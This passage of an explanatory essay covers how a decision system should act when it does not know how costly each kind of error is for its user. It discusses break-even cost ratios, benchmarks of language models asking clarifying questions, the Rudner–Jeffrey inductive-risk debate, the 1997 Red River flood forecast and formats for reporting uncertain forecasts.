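At a risk of 20 percent, the break-even ratio is 4, which means that acting and holding back are equally good if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The system only needs to ask whether a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. It should act if the answer is yes and hold back if the answer is no.

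Chajewska and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Among yes-or-no questions about how much a person values one outcome, the most valuable one is always about a point where two strategies are equally good, provided the person's values for different outcomes are independent.

Suppose the clinic's ratio could be anything from 1 to 9, all equally likely, and a false alarm costs 1. Asking whether the ratio is above 4, the break-even point, is worth 0.11. Asking whether it is above 2 or above 6 is worth 0.06, and asking whether it is above 7 is worth nothing, because acting is at least as good as not acting after either answer. For this one patient, learning the exact ratio would be worth no more than learning whether it is above 4.

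As in a longer search, users are most likely to answer wrongly when the question asks about a ratio close to their true one, where a wrong answer does the least harm. A user with a ratio of 4.5 who wrongly answers "no" loses 0.1, while a user with a ratio of 9 would lose 1 for the same mistake.

The answer may not settle the next case. For a patient with an 8 percent risk, the break-even ratio is 11.5, and a ratio known only to be above 4 could be on either side of that. A clinic with many different patients would do better to narrow down the ratio once and reuse it.

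### Whether language models ask useful questions

To ask a useful question, a model has to work out which missing fact would change its answer. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested this by giving models problems that lacked exactly one necessary fact and having them choose from a list of possible questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the best models at the time, chose correctly on more than 90 percent of school mathematics problems, but on only 50 percent of logic puzzles and 42 percent of planning puzzles.

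A lack of reasoning ability doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve every logic puzzle in at least one version that included the missing fact, but it picked the right question only 37 percent of the time. A simple search program picked the right question almost every time. All these models are now old.

*HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed. One database task was to count "quick pit stops", with "quick" left undefined. Models could ask a simulated colleague questions. On the database tasks, four models succeeded 86 to 91 percent of the time when they had all the details, but only 5 to 39 percent when they had to ask. GPT-5.4 obtained 23 percent of the missing details and Claude Opus 4.6 61 percent. Almost half of each model's questions were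 irrelevant.

The success rates understate how well the models ask questions, because overlooking one missing detail is enough to fail a task. A model with an 80 percent chance of finding each missing detail would complete only about 41 percent of tasks with four of them. A smaller model got better at both asking questions and completing tasks after training that rewarded it for finding missing details while asking few irrelevant questions.

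Every missing detail in *HiL-Bench* was essential, so the test can't show whether models ignore gaps that don't affect the result. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds of gap. In 43 planning tasks, it hid facts that only an operator knew and used an optimisation program to calculate whether each fact could change the best plan. In a sweet-making task, the price of maltose changed the best recipe. The true price of glucose syrup cut the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the recipe unchanged, so there was no reason to ask about it.

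Many of the important facts had a similar-sounding but irrelevant counterpart. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 percent of the important facts and 32 to 41 percent of the irrelevant counterparts. This small difference disappeared on the main group of large tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37 percent of the important facts.

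The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so a general question such as "any other constraints?" got no useful reply. A real colleague would often volunteer more. But after a wrong plan, 43 percent of human replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7 percent from an ordinary simulated operator.

One of the tasks also shows the danger of valuing questions one at a time. A 25-minute limit on passengers' rides did not change the best plan on its own, but it did once the other hidden facts were known. A system that valued each question separately would not have asked about the limit.

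These tests mostly concern missing facts, so they are indirect evidence about error costs. In Tang and colleagues' tasks, only 9 percent of the hidden items changed what the plan should optimise. However, small models also failed to notice when a cost was withheld, which is consistent with the results of these tests.

A program can decide more systematically whether to ask. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate the probability of each possible answer and how each answer would change its beliefs. The program then asked the question with the highest value after subtracting its burden, or stopped if no question was worth asking. In one test, the model had to guess an animal for 1 point or diagnose a disease for 10. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rival is whichever of several simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number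 of questions, did best in hindsight at each burden.

| Burden of each question | Best simpler rule | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | **8.64** |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | **7.72** |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | **5.01** |
| 0.10 | **2.28** | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | **0** | −0.96 |

At the highest burden, the best rule was never to ask. With accurate beliefs, the value-of-information rule should do at least as well on average, so its negative score suggests it overestimated what the answers were worth. The models' disease probabilities were poorly calibrated, which may be the reason. Dong and colleagues also gave every question the same burden, while a real user would probably find the tenth question more tiresome than the first.

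### Choosing without an answer

Sometimes the user doesn't reply or doesn't know the answer, or the question isn't worth interrupting them for. The next table compares the options for the patient with a 20 percent risk, with a false alarm again costing 1. The temporary step costs 0.2 and gives the system time to learn the cost ratio before choosing. Each reviewer costs 0.5.

| Fallback | Expected cost if the ratio is 1 | Expected cost if the ratio is 9 | Average |
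|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a ratio of 9 and act | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Assume a ratio of 1 and hold back | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Take a temporary step, then choose | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Defer to a reviewer who knows only the user's priorities | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Defer to a reviewer who can tell whether the patient is ill | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

If a reviewer can establish the facts, the cost ratio no longer matters, because the system no longer risks either error. A reviewer who knows only the user's priorities isn't worth asking, because the answer is worth 0.3 and getting it costs 0.5. A medical specialist who knows neither whether this patient is ill nor how the patient weighs the two errors would only replace the system's guess with another guess.

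A temporary step is worthwhile if its harm is smaller than the benefit of getting an answer. A bank could hold a suspicious payment for ten minutes while it texts the customer, provided the delay does little harm. Horvitz recommends a related approach, "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose.

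If no such step is available, the system can choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the expected cost of an action minus that of the best action for the user's true ratio. The worst-case regret is 0.6 for acting, when the ratio is 1, and 1.0 for holding back, when the ratio is 9, so the system should act. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues) applies this rule to choosing a product configuration for a user whose preferences are only partly known. Wang and Boutilier also use the rule to pick the questions that reduce worst-case regret fastest.

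The rule doesn't require a probability for each ratio, but it depends heavily on which ratios the designer considers plausible. With a range of 1 to 9, the system acts above about 17 percent. Extending the range to 99 lowers that threshold to 2 percent, even if hardly any user has a ratio that high. The scaling problem also remains. If the cost of a miss is fixed at 1, the worst-case regret is 0.6 for acting and 0.11 for holding back, so the system should hold back.

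### The cost of a "safe" default

Wrongly assuming a high cost for misses also causes losses, though designers may prefer that assumption as the cautious default. The table shows the expected loss per patient from each wrong assumption, measured in false alarms.

| Chance of disease | Assume 9 when the ratio is 1 | Assume 1 when the ratio is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | **0.76** | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.60 | **1.00** |
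| 40% | 0.20 | **3.00** |

When the cautious default is wrong, it does less harm than the opposite mistake would for high-risk patients, but more for low-risk patients, who are usually more numerous. If a clinic has 100 patients at 12 percent risk, 20 at 20 percent and 5 at 40 percent, assuming that a missed case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm when the two are equally bad adds harm equal to 89 false alarms. Assuming they are equally bad when the true ratio is 9 adds harm equal to 55.

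It may not even be clear which action is cautious. Chajewska and colleagues studied prenatal tests for Down's syndrome that carried a risk of miscarriage. Doctors commonly recommended testing to all women over 35. But the best choice depended strongly on how a woman felt about each outcome, and testing was the risky option for someone who feared a miscarriage more than any other outcome.

Doing nothing until the user replies is also a default. When the risk is 20 percent, doing nothing is right only if a miss is less than four times as bad as a false alarm.

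Chajewska and colleagues instead start from the recorded preferences of earlier patients, so the system plans for a typical user rather than an extreme one. The system asks the most valuable question, updates its recommendation and repeats until the expected loss from following the recommendation falls below a set limit. A patient whose best choice is already clear may not have to answer any questions.

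## Should an adviser give a number, a set of probabilities or a recommendation?

A system that doesn't know how bad each kind of error would be for its user can report its belief and let the user weigh the errors. Doctors, engineers and weather forecasters can do the same. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether an adviser can leave that judgment to someone else.

### Rudner and Jeffrey

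Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to judge that it is probable enough to accept, and the probability they require depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

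If wrongly passing the drug is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly discarding it, the tester should accept the claim only when its probability is above 99.9 percent. If wrongly passing the buckles is only twice as bad as wrongly discarding them, 67 percent is enough. A tester who used 95 percent for both out of habit would still be making a judgment, though an unexamined one, about how much worse one error is than the other.

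Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that whether to accept a hypothesis depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. The harm depends on how somebody uses the claim. A batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus might be good enough for pet monkeys but not for children, and the claim "this vaccine is free of live virus" doesn't specify the use. A scientific law bears on so many choices that no single estimate of the harm from error could apply to it. Jeffrey therefore suggested that the scientist's job is to assign probabilities, though he did not present this view as fully satisfactory.

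People can act on a probability without first accepting the claim as true. In one of Jeffrey's examples, a skater thinks the ice has a four-in-five chance of holding. If an afternoon's skating would be as good as a soaking would be bad, the skater should try the ice, while still believing there is a one-in-five chance of falling in.

Rudner had already answered this kind of proposal in his paper. He argued that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a judgment about how serious a mistake would be.

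An adviser does have to decide when an estimate is good enough to report, but reporting a probability still leaves much less of the weighing to the adviser. Suppose the evidence supports a 3 percent chance of a flood. If the adviser reports 4 percent, this misleads only users whose threshold for acting is between 3 and 4 percent. If the adviser instead applies a personal threshold of 5 percent and reports "no flood expected", this misleads every user with a threshold below 3 percent.

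The adviser could also report a range, such as 3 to 8 percent. Users with thresholds below 3 percent should then act, those with thresholds above 8 percent should hold back, and only those in between need a better estimate. But somebody has to choose the width of the range, so this reduces the adviser's influence without removing it.

Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for government advisers, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. For example, an agency might require its advisers to call a risk "low", "medium" or "high". An adviser whose estimate falls on the border between two of these categories has to choose one, and can reasonably consider which mistake would be worse.

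### Inductive risk in machine learning

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* traces how the debate of the 1950s and 1960s contributed to a wider dispute about whether science should be free of values. Others have applied the concept of inductive risk to machine learning.

The philosopher Karaca argues that developers cannot build or evaluate a program that sorts cases into classes without assessing inductive risk in light of its intended users' values. His point is clearest for a program that outputs only "ill" or "healthy", because the developer has already chosen the threshold. A program that outputs calibrated probabilities leaves that choice to the clinic. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, argues that some arguments that learning algorithms must contain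 value judgments are too hasty, because considerations about knowledge alone can justify parts of their design. He still concludes that applying those considerations brings in other values.

The consequences of errors also affect how thoroughly a developer should check the probabilities. Sullivan argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that inductive risk raises the standard for validating a model against the outside world. This seems to be the most practical lesson of Rudner's rejoinder. A hospital may need thousands of reviewed cases before it relies on a reported risk of 1 percent, while a shop could try out a sales forecast after a few weeks.

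When a language model tells a patient that a symptom is harmless, it does what Rudner described, because it gives a verdict without a probability. The models in the emergency referral experiments had different default cost ratios, even though nobody had stated any costs. It is hard to say whose judgment such a default represents. In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) considers people who rely on opaque algorithms without making a value judgment themselves, and suggests that the values may belong to institutions or to people who acted earlier. A patient can't easily question such a judgment, which is a reason to state the assumed costs.

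### The Red River forecast of 1997

The flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota, shows what can happen when an adviser gives a single number and it is unclear who should allow for error. On 28 February the National Weather Service said the river could crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, or at 49 feet with average precipitation. According to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), city officials added a 3-foot buffer to the 49 feet and prepared for 52.

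| Date in 1997 | Forecast or event | River level (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Outlook with average precipitation | 49 |
| 14 April | First forecast of the crest | 50 |
| 17 April | Revised forecast | 52 |
| 18 April | Revised forecast; dikes fail | 54 |
| 22 April | Actual crest | 54.35 |

The flood caused about $3.6 billion of damage in Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, the city across the river. The outlook was 5.35 feet too low, according to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*.

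The 49-foot figure was roughly a median. The National Weather Service's review of the flood, *Service Delivery*, reports that the river had reached or exceeded the higher of the two numbers in 6 of 12 outlooks between 1980 and 1997. But many users took the two numbers as a minimum and a maximum. Others thought the river would crest at exactly 49 feet. Some officials expected a margin of error, but their estimates of it ranged from 1 to 6 feet.

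The 1979 flood had encouraged this confidence. The agency had forecast 49 feet that year, the river had reached 48.8, and the city had survived. The new forecast was also 49 feet, only slightly above that record, so some residents felt prepared. The agency also kept repeating this forecast after a blizzard in early April, before it had worked out how much the new snow would add.

Earlier forecasts for East Grand Forks had been wrong by about 10 percent, or 5 feet for a flood of this size. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 feet, there was a 27 percent chance of a crest above 52 feet and a 14 percent chance of one at least as high as the actual crest, so the error in 1997 was quite ordinary. On the same assumption, dikes with only a 5 percent chance of being too low would have had to withstand 57 feet.

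The same assumption gives a rough value for higher dikes. The chance of a crest between 52 and 55 feet was about 16 percent, so another three feet of protection would have been worth up to about $570 million if the dikes had held and prevented all the damage. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only a dozen outlooks, and Grand Forks may not have been able to build that high in time. But the city had other choices besides trying to save everything. Fargo, upstream, gave up certain streets to save the rest of the city. In Grand Forks, as the forecasts rose in small steps, crews kept preparing to add "just one more foot" until it was too late to move their effort to critical buildings or higher ground.

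Better probabilities would not have been easy to produce. To forecast a water level, the agency had to convert the river's flow into a height, using a curve it had extended beyond any level measured there. The US Army Corps of Engineers had a different curve, which in hindsight gave a more accurate crest, but the forecasters learned of it only after the flood. This supports part of Rudner's rejoinder, because a forecaster must choose a curve, or weights for several curves, before calculating any probability.

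Officials had wanted a single number, and the National Research Council found that relying on one in effect passed responsibility from the city to the forecasters. Pielke (1999) examined forecasts and responsibilities in the flood in *Who decides?* and concluded, according to the summary in Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*, that local officials should decide how to fight a flood. In Pielke's view, the Weather Service should not determine how much risk a community faces, but it should understand and communicate the uncertainty in its forecasts. This is close to Jeffrey's division of labour. It requires the adviser to report enough for the city to do its part, and the unlabelled forecast of 49 feet did not give the city enough.

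### Adding the same margin twice

An adviser who worries about missing a disaster may instead raise the forecast. The National Research Council suggests that this may have happened in March 2001, when forecasters predicted a major snowstorm for the large cities of the American East Coast and most of the snow fell elsewhere. The media and officials remembered a surprise storm from the year before and did not want to miss another. The danger is that users may add their own safety margin to the one already in the forecast.

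Suppose an adviser believes that demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. Each unit short costs the shop 9 and each unit left over costs 1, so the adviser reports the 0.9 quantile, 125.6. The shop manager assumes that this is the mean and adds the margin of 25.6 units again.

| Who adds a margin | Order | Chance of running short | Implied cost ratio | Expected cost |
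|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 50% | 1 | 80 |
| Adviser only | 125.6 | 10% | 9 | **35** |
| Adviser and manager | 151.3 | 0.5% | About 190 | 52 |
| Adviser, manager and head office | 176.9 | 0.006% | About 16,600 | 77 |

The second margin is the same size as the first, but it raises the implied cost ratio from 9 to about 190 because the tail of a bell curve thins out so quickly. The expected cost rises by almost half. With a third margin, the shop does hardly any better than with no margin, even though each person added the amount that would be right for a forecast of the mean.

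The opposite misunderstanding costs even more in this example. If the adviser reports the mean and the manager assumes it already includes a margin, the shop orders 100 units and its expected cost is 80. Residents made this kind of mistake when they read the Red River outlook as a maximum.

Even with correct beliefs about demand and the correct cost ratio, the adviser and the manager can make either mistake and order the wrong amount if they disagree about what the reported number represents. A label such as "90 percent chance of being enough" would prevent this. Gneiting asks whoever requests a forecast to name the summary they want, and an adviser should likewise name the summary they give.

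### What the user needs to know

The next table gives five ways to report the same belief about demand.

| Format | Example | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average demand is 100 | How uncertain demand is, and their own cost ratio |
| One labelled quantile | 90% chance that demand is at most 126 | Whether 90% suits their costs |
| Several quantiles | 50%: 100; 75%: 113; 90%: 126; 99%: 147 | Their cost ratio and how to choose a quantile from it |
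| Probability with break-even ratio | 10% chance of selling the 126th unit, so stock it if a lost sale is more than 9 times as bad as a leftover unit | Whether their ratio is above or below 9 |
| Recommendation with assumed costs | Order 126, assuming a lost sale is 9 times as bad as a leftover unit | Whether the assumption fits |

A single quantile is the answer for a user whose costs match it, but other users need more information to adapt it. For example, a belief with a median of 100 units can have the same 0.9 quantile, about 126, as a bell curve with a mean of 113 and a standard deviation of 10. A user who considers both errors equally bad should order 100 units under the first belief and 113 under the second.

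Several quantiles can serve many users at once, which matters when one forecast goes to a whole city. *Probabilistic Forecasting and the Reshaping of Flood Risk Management* (2016) points out that the same flood costs different people different amounts, and that people whose protection is expensive relative to their possible loss may need more certainty before acting. If moving furniture upstairs costs a household $100 and saves $5,000, the household should do it when the chance of a flood is above 2 percent. A factory that must spend $50,000 on a shutdown to save $200,000 should wait until the chance is above 25 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, the household should move its furniture and the factory should stay open, so no single recommendation is right for both.

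The break-even format is the easiest for a user who has one decision and only a rough idea of how much worse one error is than the other. The system states the break-even ratio instead of asking whether the user's own ratio is above it, so the user can apply it without replying. The format becomes cumbersome when there are many possible actions, each with its own break-even ratio.

A recommendation requires the least work from the user, but the user has to notice when the assumed costs are wrong. Someone who considers both errors equally bad and still orders 126 units has an expected cost more than 70 percent higher than necessary. The adviser should mention that the recommendation already includes a margin. Rudner thought that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgments, and an adviser can meet that requirement by stating the assumed costs. If the adviser adds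 the probability, the user can also weigh the errors again, as Jeffrey wanted.

For a patient asking a chatbot about chest pain, a combination would work better than any one format. The reply could recommend going to hospital, give the chance of an emergency as 8 percent, and explain that the advice would change only if the patient considered a missed emergency less than about 12 times as bad as a needless trip. Most patients would need only the recommendation, but a doctor reviewing the advice could check the probability and the threshold.

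### How forecasts changed, and how people use them

The National Weather Service (1998) recommended that its forecasters look into giving explicit probabilities that the Red River would exceed various levels. By 2009 the public was getting a level with its probability attached, as when MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009) reported a 50 percent chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo. Forecasters had combined current conditions with the weather of each of the past 58 years to get a range of possible levels. With only 58 scenarios, the median is much more dependable than the extremes. The National Weather Service's *Probabilistic Hydrologic Outlook* (2017) gives the chances of exceeding minor, moderate and major flood levels, so people with different costs can use the same outlook.

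The change was slower for short-term forecasts. Hoss (2013) reported in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* that emergency managers still received a single expected water level for each of the next four days. These forecasts could be several feet off and tended to be too low, increasingly so for later days. An emergency manager who treated them as medians would have prepared for too little water, even if preparing for too much cost the same as preparing for too little.

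In interviews after the 1997 flood, some users asked for a range, some for a single best estimate and some for a full set of probabilities. Others would accept a range only if it was narrow, such as two feet. Forecasters cannot honestly give a range that narrow when past errors were about five feet.

Some said they would like a range but would use only its highest value, so the forecaster's choice of range would determine their margin. In the demand example, the top of an 80 percent range is the 0.9 quantile, 126 units, which suits a cost ratio of 9. The top of a 98 percent range is the 0.99 quantile, 147 units, which suits a ratio of 99. A forecaster who widened the range to be safe would make these users act as if shortages were 11 times as costly as before, without anyone having discussed costs.

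Plain words can also move people to act. In March 1997, a Weather Service representative told a press conference to expect "more water than you've ever seen before", and flood insurance purchases rose sharply afterwards. The National Research Council takes this as a sign that the public understood the warning, though the wording may not have caused the rise, since people were also hearing about record snow. The warning gave no probability or height, so it could help a household decide to buy insurance but not an engineer decide how high to build.

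The interviews and insurance sales show what people misread and what they responded to, but not which format leads to the best decisions. The classroom experiment by Baek, Fu and colleagues comes closer to showing this for advice from AI. But the participants who also saw the language model's advice had better information as well as more explanation, so their higher scores may have had little to do with the format.

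An experiment to isolate the effect of format would have to give everyone the same belief and costs, vary only how the adviser reports the belief, and measure the cost of the resulting choices. Like the ordering tests, it would need at least two cost ratios. With only one, a recommendation that happened to assume the right costs would look better than a set of quantiles.
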